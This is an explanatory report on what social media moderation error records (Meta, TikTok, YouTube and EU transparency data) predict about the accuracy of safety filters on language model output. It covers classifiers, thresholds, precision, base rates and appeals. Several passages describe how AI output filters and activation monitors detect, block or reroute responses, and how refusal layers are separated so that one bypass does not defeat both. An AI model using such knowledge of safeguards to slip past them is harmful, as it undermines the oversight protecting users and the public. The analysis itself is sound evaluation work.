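# What Social Media Moderation Errors Predict for Filtering Language Model Output at Scale

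## How platforms and language models filter content, and how errors are counted

Content moderation means deciding which posts stay up on a social media platform and which are removed, restricted or labeled. People on Facebook and Instagram post billions of items a day, far more than human staff can read, so software makes most of these decisions. It takes down some posts that the rules allow and leaves up some that they forbid. Company reports, user appeals and outside reviews have documented those errors for years. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use similar software to filter their models' output, but they publish much less about its mistakes. Can the error records of social media moderation predict how often filters on model output will err, and with what consequences?

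The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a European Union law that requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions, hear users' complaints and publish indicators of how often their automated systems make errors. The Oversight Board is an independent body of experts that reviews selected moderation decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

### From upload to appeal on a platform

Meta's first check on a post can come before it is public. When software detects a likely violation, Meta warns the user, who can then edit or delete the post, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024).

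After upload, automated moderation works by matching or by prediction. *Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) takes this distinction from earlier research. Matching compares a new item with items the company has already ruled on, often using hashes, which are short digital fingerprints computed from a file. Platforms use matching mainly for terrorist and copyrighted material. Meta keeps its past rulings on images and videos in Media Matching Service banks. Human reviewers have marked the contents of each bank as violating or permitted, and each bank has its own rule for what happens to a match. A single ruling, right or wrong, can therefore apply to a great many copies.

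When nobody has judged an item before, a classifier, a program trained on past examples, estimates how likely it is to break a particular rule. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a separate enforcement system that uses this estimate to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to human reviewers. According to the Oversight Board, the inputs to this step include the probability of a violation, the severity of the suspected violation and how fast the post is spreading. The step also involves a confidence threshold, the score above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also removes more innocent posts.

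Meta illustrates the difficulty with three nearly identical images. The first contains false health information, the second is a screenshot of the first with a computer's menu bar along the top, and the third differs from the first by two small word changes that make the headline true. A person can tell them apart at a glance. Software that matches images loosely enough to catch the screenshot may also remove the corrected version, but making it strict enough to spare that version may cause it to miss the screenshot.

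According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, updated in October 2023, most removals on Facebook and Instagram were automatic, and review teams handled the remaining suspect items. Meta then trains its classifiers on the reviewers' decisions. Reports from users enter the same system, where software also settles the cases it can analyze. The human share of this work is likely to shrink further. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, from March 2026, describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", in which newer AI systems take over wherever they have consistently beaten the existing methods in tests. People keep the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

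A user whose post is restricted should then receive a notice, which the DSA calls a statement of reasons. According to Papaevangelou and Votta, it must give the nature of the restriction, the facts and rule behind it, the role of automation in finding the post and deciding on it, and how to contest the decision. Platforms also file these statements in a public database that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has maintained since September 2023.

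The last step is the appeal, which the DSA guarantees to users in the EU. The user asks the company to review its decision, and the company either restores the post or upholds the decision. In some appeals to Meta, the user can add context, for instance that the post was a joke or was meant to raise awareness of what it showed.

### From prompt to block in a language model

Developers train language models to decline dangerous requests, so a model can refuse without any filter. It generates the refusal as text, like any other answer. An output filter, also called a guardrail, is a separate automated check that can block, stop or reroute a response regardless of what the model would have written.

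OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish a model's own refusals from filtering by separate classifiers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection of abuse as separate layers of protection. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that a response stopped by a classifier carries a machine-readable marker, whereas a refusal by the model itself arrives as standard text. According to the system card for its GPT-5.6 models (a safety report that accompanies a release), OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" them, so that a trick that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other.

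This separation makes errors harder to count. A user who receives a refusal to a harmless question may not know or care whether it came from the model or the filter, so a tally of user complaints will mix the two. Trained refusals also change what reaches the filter, because the more harmful requests the model declines by itself, the fewer harmful answers remain for an output filter to find.

Filtering begins with the prompt, the text that the user sends. Anthropic runs classifiers on every user request to its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, attached files and web search results. A passage in a document that the user didn't write, and may never have read, can therefore trigger the filter. The filter stops some requests before the model generates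 any text.

Other checks run while the model is writing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes classifiers, used in higher-risk cases, that monitor the model's activations, the internal numerical states from which it generates text. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream of text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the response or lets it resume. An alarm that the later check clears only delays the response briefly, so it should not count as a wrong block. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* similarly notes that more false alarms are acceptable in a first stage that only sends content for further checking than in one that refuses.

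After a confirmed flag, Anthropic can refuse the request or use a fallback, sending the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that a refusal usually names the policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology. The document tells developers to discard any text received before the stop, and warns that benign work in these areas can trigger the classifiers. In Anthropic's own apps, a notice tells the user about the switch to another model, and the user can edit the message and retry, or report a wrong block through a feedback button.

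Repeated flags can have consequences for the account. OpenAI may send an account that reaches a defined risk threshold to deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer. It may then add monitoring, restrict access to certain capabilities, point the user to a program for vetted professionals or, if the concern is more serious, suspend or ban the account.

In both platform moderation and language model filtering, a classifier produces a score, a threshold turns the score into an action, and a second review may follow. The two differ more in what they judge than in these steps. A platform judges a finished post, usually one with an audience, and strangers who find it offensive can report it. A model filter judges an exchange that is still under way and that normally only one person will read. If that person asked for the harmful answer and got it, nobody in the conversation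 has a reason to complain, so misses by model filters are probably harder to discover than misses on a public platform.

### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

Each filter decision has one of four outcomes. If the filter acts on a violating item, the result is a true positive, and if it leaves a permitted item alone, the result is a true negative. A false positive occurs when the filter acts on permitted content or a harmless exchange. A false negative, or miss, occurs when it lets a violating item through.

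Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break its rules. Its filter removes 600 of the violating posts and, by mistake, 198 of the 99,000 permitted ones. The first column of figures below shows this case. The other columns show the same filter and number of posts, but with fewer violations. All the counts are invented.

| Out of 100,000 posts | 1,000 violate | 100 violate | 10 violate |
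|---|---|---|---|
| Violating, removed (true positives) | 600 | 60 | 6 |
| Violating, missed (false negatives) | 400 | 40 | 4 |
| Permitted, removed (false positives) | 198 | 200 | 200 |
| Permitted, left up (true negatives) | 98,802 | 99,700 | 99,790 |
| Accuracy | 99.40% | 99.76% | 99.80% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Flag rate | 0.80% | 0.26% | 0.21% |
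| Precision | 75% | 23% | 3% |

The base rate is the share of all items that are violating or harmful, here 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Recall is the share of violating items that the system caught, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly acted on. Precision is the share of the filter's actions that were correct. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the filter flags, rightly or wrongly. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right.

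Accuracy is the least informative of these measures. The filter in the 1% case scores 99.4% while missing four in every ten violations, because most posts are permitted and it correctly leaves nearly all of them up. A filter that never removed anything would score 99.0%. Where only 100 posts violate the rules, it would score 99.9%, higher than the working filter. Under the reporting template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), platforms are asked to report accuracy, precision and recall separately, which helps somewhat. Comparisons between platforms still require care. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight large platforms whose first reports under the new template it examined.

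Precision collapses across the table although the filter has not changed at all. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the relation is

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

As violations get rarer, *rb* shrinks toward zero while *f*(1 − *b*) hardly changes. For this filter, most removals are wrong once fewer than about one post in 300 violates the rules. To keep precision at 75% with only 10 violations in 100,000 posts, the company would have to cut the false positive rate a hundredfold, from 0.2% to 0.002%, without losing recall.

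This base-rate effect is the main reason a platform's precision figure can't be applied directly to a model filter. If requests for help with a biological weapon are much rarer among chatbot conversations than spam is among posts, a filter with the same recall and false positive rate will have much lower precision on the conversations. Recall and the false positive rate transfer somewhat better because neither is calculated from the base rate, but both depend on the company's threshold and on how many borderline cases the traffic contains.

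The measures also differ in how much work they take to obtain. The flag rate requires only a count of how often the filter fired, with no review of whether it was right. This count includes correct flags, but the flag rate can come close to an error rate when violations are rare. In the table, when 10 in 100,000 posts are violations and the filter flags 0.21% of posts, nearly all the flags are false positives. To estimate precision, reviewers check a sample of the items on which the filter acted. Recall takes the most work to estimate, because someone has to search the traffic that the filter let through. At the lowest base rate in the table, a random sample of 10,000 posts would contain on average one violation, caught or missed.

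Platform records also repeatedly include two other figures, prevalence and the reversal rate. Prevalence is Meta's estimate of the share of content views that went to violating content, so a missed post seen by a million people raises prevalence far more than one that nobody opens. The reversal rate is the share of decided appeals that overturned the original decision. It covers only contested decisions, so it can differ considerably from the error rate among all decisions.

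The unit of counting also matters for model filters. Anthropic explains that after a fallback in its apps, the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user switches back. One wrong flag can therefore affect a dozen later answers, which a count of flags would record as a single error.

All of these measures depend on someone deciding what a correct action is. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its scope, and a false negative as in-scope content that it misses. The scope deliberately includes research that could serve good or bad ends, such as work in virology and toxicology. A scientist who wants to grow a pathogen for a live vaccine may therefore lose access to the stronger model without this counting as an error. The company also deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests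 as a safety margin, and it does count those as false positives. On the same traffic, a filter will show fewer wrong blocks when measured against the company's scope than when every harmless user it turns away is counted.

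## Error rates that platforms measure themselves

For most of 2025, Meta reported its progress on wrongful removals only in relative terms. In January, it announced steps to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. By August, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% on a weekly basis. It gave no starting figure, so outsiders couldn't tell whether many errors remained. Meta published absolute figures in December 2025, and the first EU reports in a common format cover the second half of that year.

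### Meta's enforcement precision

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) covers July to September, when people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta removed less than 1% of that content and estimated that it removed less than 0.1% by mistake. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong.

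The 0.1% and the one in ten measure the same errors, the first as a share of everything posted and the second as a share of removals. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, also reported that the company counted over 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and over 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, or about 570,000 a day in total. If people posted 200 billion items, the lowest number that fits "hundreds of billions", about 0.03% were removed in error, well below the published ceiling of 0.1%.

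Meta estimates precision by having people relabel samples of content it has acted on. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label the same item, with a third settling any disagreements. The samples span multiple languages, and the method gives a 95% confidence interval. Sampling error is fairly easy to control, since a simple random sample of about 3,500 removals would estimate a precision near 90% to within one percentage point.

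The labels are a bigger source of doubt. Labelers judge by Meta's own rules, however broad those are. Meta has already acted on every item in the sample, and a labeler who knows this may lean toward agreeing with the first decision. Meta acknowledges that labelers make mistakes but thinks these typically don't affect the result. The measurement covers "the majority" of enforcement actions under the company's content rules, so it leaves out an unknown share.

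A quarterly average can also hide a short failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had more than doubled the number of false positives during "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. Meta said its rate of mistakes was otherwise consistent but did not say how long the period lasted. At the previous quarter's pace, each day of doubled errors would have added more than half a million wrongful removals, yet two such days would have raised the quarter's total by only about 2%.

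At the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). If Instagram started just above 87%, its share of wrong removals fell from nearly 13% to about 8%. Some of that drop could come from the measurement, because Meta was still widening the measurement's coverage and had changed how it trained reviewers in late 2025. Meta discussed the training's effect only on prevalence, where it was plainly visible.

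### Prevalence as an indirect measure of misses

Precision does not measure violations that stay up. Meta relies on prevalence for those, which Facebook (2021) described as the violating content people see "because we missed it". The company samples views of content and labels how many were of violating items. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) put the prevalence of hate speech at 0.10% to 0.11% for July to September 2020, or 10 to 11 views in every 10,000.

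Prevalence measures exposure to violating content, which is arguably closer to harm than recall is, but nobody can turn it into a miss rate without knowing how many violating items the filter stopped. Recall would count a post as caught whether Meta blocked it at upload or removed it after a million views, but prevalence would include those million views. If people post twice as many violating items and the filter catches the same share, prevalence doubles while recall stays the same.

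Prevalence is also expensive to measure well because violations are rare. With simple random sampling, an interval as narrow as 0.10% to 0.11% would require about 1.5 million labeled views. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest reduces the cost. Each day the company samples items with a probability that rises with their views and with a risk score from its safety models. A language model then labels the sample, so the risk scores affect which items are sampled but not what counts as a violation. The company divides each item's contribution to the estimate by its chance of selection, so an item that was ten times as likely to be sampled gets a tenth of the weight.

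Pinterest has run this system daily for over a year. The company keeps prevalence levels for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can learn how it measures prevalence but little about how much harmful content its moderation misses. Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. Some users seek out harmful content and so don't report it.

Errors in labeling matter much more for prevalence than for precision. Suppose true prevalence is 0.10% and reviewers recognize every violation, but also mislabel 5 in every 10,000 permitted views. Measured prevalence is then 0.15%, half as much again as the truth. If reviewers have recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the standard correction, which Dobi and colleagues give as an option, is

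true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Pinterest usually prefers to track *r* and *f* over time and leave the main figure uncorrected.

Meta's reported prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changed review workflows. Training alone could produce a rise of that size. If the true prevalence were 0.10%, reviewers would report 0.065% if they recognized 65% of violations and 0.095% if they recognized 95%. Meta had given similar explanations for the two preceding quarters, and in the second quarter it said explicitly that views of violating nudity on Instagram had not increased.

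The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook is harder to interpret. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported a rise from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to more sharing of such content and to its own efforts to reduce mistakes. For the second quarter, Meta again cited changes made to reduce mistakes. Meta said the third quarter's increase, to 0.19–0.20%, was "largely" due to reviewer training. Prevalence then fell to 0.15–0.16% after adjustments to detection technology, but "real world events" pushed it to 0.20–0.21% by the second quarter of 2026, roughly triple the level eighteen months earlier. Meta's explanations for early 2025 suggest that fewer wrongful removals came with more misses, but that effect can't be separated from the other causes using the published figures.

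In March 2026, Meta announced another change in measurement, saying that its next reports would use AI tools to measure prevalence. The next report showed the prevalence of nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credited language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. That may well be right, but Meta also changed its labeling method in the same half-year, so the new method could explain some of the drop.

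A change in the rules can have the same effect as a change in reviewers. YouTube publishes a similar measure, the Violative View Rate. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, the rate rose slightly in 2025 after YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling. Videos that had been permitted became violations, so YouTube's measured misses increased even if its filter worked as before.

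### The first harmonized EU figures

The DSA reports include recall, which Meta's global reports do not. Trujillo and colleagues compiled the overall accuracy, precision and recall that eight platforms reported for their automated moderation in the second half of 2025. The last column below gives the share of violating items in the set that each platform evaluated, inferred from these three measures on the assumption that they all come from that set. Ranges allow for rounding.

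| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 63–86% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible (over 100%) |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.998 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
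| YouTube (user content) | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 0.977 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

Trujillo and colleagues tested the quality of the platforms' reporting, not their moderation. They collected all 630 million statements of reasons that the eight platforms had sent to the EU database for those six months, and compared them with the platforms' own summary reports. The comparison covered user numbers, delays, automation, actions the platforms took on their own initiative, and actions that followed outside notices. The researchers then scored each platform from 1 to 5 on both its database submissions and its summary reports, giving completeness the most weight because nobody can reconstruct missing data.

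The platforms' reports and the database should describe the same activity, and for some platforms the figures are close. Facebook reported 172 million own-initiative actions under its terms of service, and the database held 184 million. YouTube reported 30 million for user content, but the database held only 170,000. Snapchat reported 19.8 million and had 690,000 in the database, while LinkedIn reported 4 million and had 150,000. X reported 20.9 million and filed no statements for them.

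The accuracy figures concern automated moderation, which is among the worst-documented points. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports, yet marked none of their database entries as fully automated. X labeled almost all of its entries as free of automation even though it made the decisions on the day the content appeared, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. X also filed almost nothing for the first 56 days, and its median filing delay was 30.9 days. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days.

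The rules require platforms to report the accuracy measures in each of the EU's 24 official languages. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all of them, while X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The study inconsistently places LinkedIn in both groups. X still scored 4.67 out of 5 for its reports, the same as Facebook and Instagram, and 1.00 for its database entries. A platform can earn a high score by completing the template carefully, even if its recall figure doesn't mean what a reader would expect.

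### The denominator problem

A recall figure depends as much on the set of items evaluated as on the filter. The three published measures are enough to work out how many violations the set contained, provided that they all describe one set. Let *b* be the share of violating items, *A* accuracy, *p* precision and *r* recall. Misses make up *b*(1 − *r*) of all items. Wrong flags make up *br*(1 − *p*)/*p*, because a filter with precision *p* makes (1 − *p*)/*p* wrong flags for each correct one. Together they account for all the errors, so

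*b* = (1 − *A*) / [(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*].

For YouTube's user content, the errors are 1.08% of items and the expression in brackets is almost exactly 1, so *b* is about 1.1%. A million items would contain about 10,800 violations. The filter would catch 16 of them and flag two or three permitted items by mistake. A program that flagged nothing would also have an accuracy of 98.9%. Most of YouTube's set is harmless, as with ordinary uploads, but a recall of 0.15% can hardly describe the company's moderation as a whole. It may count as catches only the removals that involved no human at any stage. Trujillo and colleagues report the number without explaining how YouTube obtained it.

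TikTok's figures imply the reverse, a set in which about 964 of every 1,000 items are violations and 36 are permitted. The filter would correctly flag 904 violations, miss 60, and wrongly flag 22 of the permitted items, a false positive rate of about 60%. If it did this on ordinary uploads, TikTok would be removing most of what people post. More likely, TikTok evaluated items that an earlier filter, user reports, or something similar had already singled out. Its recall of 0.938 would then be the share of violations caught among those items. Violations that were never singled out would not be in the set, so they could not lower the score.

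The assumption that all of a platform's measures come from a single set of items fails for Snapchat. Its precision and recall imply errors on at most about 11% of items, even if every item were a violation, but its accuracy of 0.84 means errors on 16%. Snapchat must have used different sets for different measures, or averaged them across countries in a way that made them inconsistent. Other platforms may have done the same, and the shares in the table's last column are reliable only where the assumption holds.

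Facebook could have a better filter than TikTok despite reporting lower recall in the table. Facebook appears to catch about half of all violations and TikTok nearly all of them, but these figures aren't comparable because the platforms seem to have tested on different mixes of content. Facebook's set seems to be almost entirely permitted content, where a filter has to find rare violations, while TikTok's seems to consist almost entirely of violations.

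### Two precision figures for Facebook

Facebook's EU precision is 0.96, while its global figures are "more than 90%" for the third quarter of 2025 and around 91% at the end of June 2026. The difference is probably due more to what the figures cover than to region or period. The EU figure covers automated moderation, whereas the global figures cover decisions by both software and human reviewers. They may also cover different kinds of action.

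Meta's global precision figure covers content, but in the EU Facebook acts mostly against accounts. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 108.7 million account terminations in the first half of 2025, against 23.8 million removals of organic content (users' ordinary posts, as opposed to ads and Marketplace listings). Account restrictions were also the majority of actions on both Facebook and Instagram in the second half, according to *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a review of the harmonized reports by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati. The review also found that Facebook had filed 70% of its decisions under "other", so a reader can't easily work out what a pooled figure contains.

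Fake accounts created in bulk are probably easier to identify than a hateful joke, and their owners have less reason to object. An older EU indicator, which Meta reported before the common format, fits this explanation. The "automation overturn rate" was the percentage of automated actions that Meta later reversed. For Facebook and Instagram combined, it was 4.1% in the first half of 2025. For organic content on Facebook, it was 10.7% in English, 18.5% in German and 23.1% in Italian, and the lowest rate among the 24 languages was 5.9%, in Slovenian. The combined rate was lower than the rate for any single language, so it must include a large volume of actions that Meta rarely reverses.

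Account terminations could explain this. Facebook made 105.4 million automated terminations in that half-year and 19.3 million automated removals of organic content. As a hypothetical example, if Meta reversed 15% of the content removals and 2% of the terminations, the combined overturn rate would be 4.0%, well below the rate for content alone.

If 4.1% of actions were overturned, 95.9% were not, which rounds to the EU figure of 0.96. Meta may have used its old method to fill in the new template, counting every action it did not reverse as correct. The match is weak evidence of this, since the 4.1% covers an earlier period and combines both platforms. If Meta did use this method, the EU figure would miss every error that nobody discovered or contested. Meta warned that some reversals are not errors and that some errors are never reversed.

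### Which figures can be compared

Facebook's and Instagram's global precision figures for the same period can be compared because Meta measures both in the same way. It is also reasonable to compare either platform with its own past when the change is large and Meta reports no new training or coverage. Prevalence comparisons need the same care, and they make sense only within one policy area. Meta's prevalence for violent content and YouTube's rate for all violating views have different numerators, so the lower figure doesn't show which platform's filter misses less.

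Most of the EU figures aren't comparable across platforms. Recall and accuracy depend on how each company chose its set of items. Precision is somewhat safer to compare because it covers only the items the filter acted on, but the mix of posts, ads and accounts can still change it by several points. Facebook's precision of 0.96 therefore shouldn't replace the global 91% as an estimate of how often Meta is right to remove a post.

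For filters on model output, the most useful number is probably Meta's figure of at most 0.1% of all content removed in error. Its denominator is everything people posted, so it is close to a false positive rate, and an AI company could calculate the share of all exchanges blocked in error. The two shares would cover different traffic, because many posts on Meta's platforms are birthday wishes and holiday photos that are clearly within the rules, while a model that biologists use for laboratory work receives many harmless questions close to what its rules prohibit. There is no equivalent benchmark for violations that filters miss, because Meta's global reports give exposure instead of recall, and the EU recall figures are based on sets of content that the platforms chose themselves.

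## Appeal records and what reversals reveal

Users, not platforms, choose which decisions to appeal, and some companies treat the outcomes as a test of accuracy. TikTok (2023), in its first DSA report, called data on appeals against automated removals "the relevant measure" of how well its moderation technology worked. In an April 2026 reply to an article about mass reporting, TikTok (2026) gave a figure as data on its accuracy: it had restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025. Yet in the EU, TikTok reversed 46% of the decisions that users challenged in the second half of that year. Neither figure is an error rate, though the first is closer to one.

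### How often platforms reverse themselves

In the DSA's first two years, users challenged 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own appeal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Platforms' reports varied widely in format and categories until the common template took effect in July 2025, as the Commission acknowledges, so the total is more useful for judging scale than for comparing companies.

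The first harmonized reports show a higher rate. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, used the machine-readable versions to count 17.7 million full or partial reversals among 45.3 million decided complaints in the second half of 2025, or 39%. The count excludes another 17.8 million complaints about Google Search because Google disclosed no outcomes for them. Depending on those outcomes, the overall rate could be between 28% and 56%.

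The number of challenges Maynard reports is plausible, since the Commission's total averages about 41 million per half-year. The reversal rates are harder to confirm. Maynard puts them between 30% and 40% for Facebook and Instagram, but Meta's own report for the first half of 2025 lists roughly 9.5 million Facebook complaints, of which about 22% succeeded. Either Meta reversed itself more often in the second half of the year or the new template counts complaints differently.

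Reversal rates vary widely between services. The online retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions that users contested, Google Shopping 90.3% and Amazon 67.1%, while Snapchat reversed 11.8% and YouTube 9.6%. The gap between SHEIN and YouTube does not establish that SHEIN's moderation is ten times as bad.

Even for a single small platform, the success rate of appeals depends on which appeals are counted. Automattic, which owns the blogging platform Tumblr, approved 3,488 user appeals in the second half of 2025, rejected 3,935 and classed 865 as duplicates. The success rate was 42% with duplicates included and 47% without them.

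TikTok also publishes global counts of the videos it restores. IT-Online reported that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million (4.8%) after further review. Daily Pakistan's figures for the second quarter were 189 million removed and about 7.4 million restored (3.9%). The share may have risen because TikTok made more mistakes, more users appealed, or reviewers became more generous. The share also differs between countries. The counts in Communicate Online's *TikTok removes 11.7 million violative videos across MENA in Q4 2025* work out to about 2.4% in Lebanon and 5.3% in the United Arab Emirates, a difference that could also come from the filter or from the users.

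### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and 90 of those removals are mistakes, a 9% error rate close to the one Meta measures on Facebook. Suppose also that 20% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, compared with 5% of the others, and that reviewers decide every appeal correctly. The first group files 18 appeals and wins them all, while the second files about 45 and loses them all. About 28% of appeals therefore succeed, which is three times the error rate.

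In general, if a share *e* of removals is wrong, a share *w* of the wrongly affected users appeals and a share *c* of the others does, then

reversal rate = *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*c*).

For a given error rate, the reversal rate depends only on the ratio of *w* to *c*. If both groups appealed equally often, the reversal rate would equal the error rate. The ratio in the example is four, but a platform with a ratio of 20 would have the same 28% reversal rate with fewer than 2% of its removals wrong. An outsider who saw only the reversal rate could not tell the two platforms apart.

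The invented appeal rates are plausible. In the first half of 2025, EU users appealed 9.5% of Facebook's removals of organic content and won 35% of those appeals. If 9% of the removals were wrong and Meta's reviewers decided every appeal correctly, then users appealed about 37% of the wrongful removals and 7% of the correct ones.

The table below, calculated from Meta's counts by policy, shows how much appeal behavior varies within one platform. The shares are approximate because some complaints and restorations concern removals from earlier periods.

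| Facebook in the EU, first half of 2025 | Actions (millions) | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Restored on appeal, as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1.58 | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.92 | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.36 | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Spam | 10.94 | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.88 | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
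| Fraud and deception | 0.59 | 24% | 54% | 12.8% |
| All organic content | 23.80 | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |
| Account terminations | 108.74 | 3.5% | 23% | 0.8% |

Users won 94% of their appeals over cybersecurity removals and 12% over hateful conduct, but Meta restored the same share of removed posts under both rules because few people appealed cybersecurity removals. The appeal success rate alone therefore makes Meta's cybersecurity enforcement look misleadingly bad. A likely reason for the few appeals is that people who spread malicious links in bulk don't bother to appeal, whereas people accused of hateful conduct often feel they did nothing wrong, even when the rules clearly forbid what they wrote.

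### A lower bound on error

The last column of the table is more useful than the reversal rate. It divides successful appeals by all of the platform's actions, including uncontested ones. If every reversal corrects a real mistake, this share is a lower bound on the error rate, which also includes mistakes that nobody appealed. In the example with 1,000 removals, the bound is 1.8% and the true error rate is 9%.

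If Meta's reversals were correct, at least one in eight of Facebook's fraud removals was wrong, so its fraud enforcement was probably less precise than its removals overall. TikTok's global figures also give a minimum for its false positive rate. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos, about 0.5% of uploads, and restored 4.8% of them, so it wrongly removed at least 0.02% of all uploads. That is close to the 0.03% or less implied by Meta's figures, but Meta's figure is an estimate of all its wrong removals and TikTok's is a minimum, so TikTok's true rate could be several times higher.

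The lower bound that reversals place on the error rate can be far below the true rate, as Snapchat's figures show. Snapchat reversed roughly 15,400 decisions in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard, and took 19.8 million actions on its own initiative, according to Trujillo and colleagues, so the bound is about 0.08%. Its reported precision of 0.94 would mean that 6% of its actions were wrong, about 75 times the bound. Snapchat's accuracy measures are inconsistent with each other, so the 6% figure deserves little trust, but only a very large correction would close the gap.

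Appeal records also omit errors that a platform finds itself. Meta's automation overturn rate for organic content on Facebook, which counts reversals made for any reason, was at least 5.9% in every official EU language. At 5.9%, Meta would have restored more than 1.1 million of the 19.3 million posts it removed automatically. Users won back only 786,000 posts on appeal, including posts that human reviewers had removed. Unless the overturn rate was much lower for posts outside those languages, Meta must have restored several hundred thousand posts that nobody had appealed, perhaps after correcting wrong entries in its matching banks.

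Reviewers sometimes restore posts that did break the rules, so not every reversal marks a wrong removal. The bound still holds as long as these mistaken restorations are fewer than the wrong removals that nobody corrects. In the example, it would hold even if reviewers granted every appeal, because about 64 posts would be restored and 90 removals were wrong. But if only 1% of removals were wrong, granting every appeal would restore about 52 posts, although only 10 had been wrongly removed. The more precise a filter is, the more easily a lenient appeals team can make it look worse than it is. Model filters that look for very rare harms are less prone to this problem, because most of their flags are likely to be false.

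TikTok's EU figures may contain an example. Its 7.1 million reversals in the second half of 2025 equal 2.8% of the 259 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative, while its reported precision of 0.976 implies that 2.4% of automated actions were wrong. If reversals were a lower bound on errors and both figures covered the same decisions, the first percentage could not be higher than the second. TikTok may have reversed some correct decisions, or the complaints may cover decisions that the precision figure leaves out, such as decisions to leave a reported video up. TikTok may also still calculate precision from appeals, as its 2023 report would suggest, in which case the two numbers are similar because they share a source, and neither confirms the other.

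### Who appeals, and what a reversal means

Many users with a good case never appeal. They may expect to lose, be unable to find the form, or see the notice only after the post has stopped being relevant. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's mechanisms for challenging moderation decisions do not comply with the DSA, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The problem is probably not confined to Meta. The accounting firm KPMG compared the independent audits that the DSA requires and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions in 2024–2025 on the content moderation rules, especially the article on handling complaints.

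Penalties could discourage appeals too. The DSA lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly file baseless complaints, and Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube imposed 1.52 million. Some of those people were presumably abusing the system, which would help explain why YouTube grants only 9.6% of complaints and would make that rate a poor measure of how often its moderation is right. Slow decisions are a less likely deterrent, at least at Meta, which took a median of 0.9 hours to decide a complaint.

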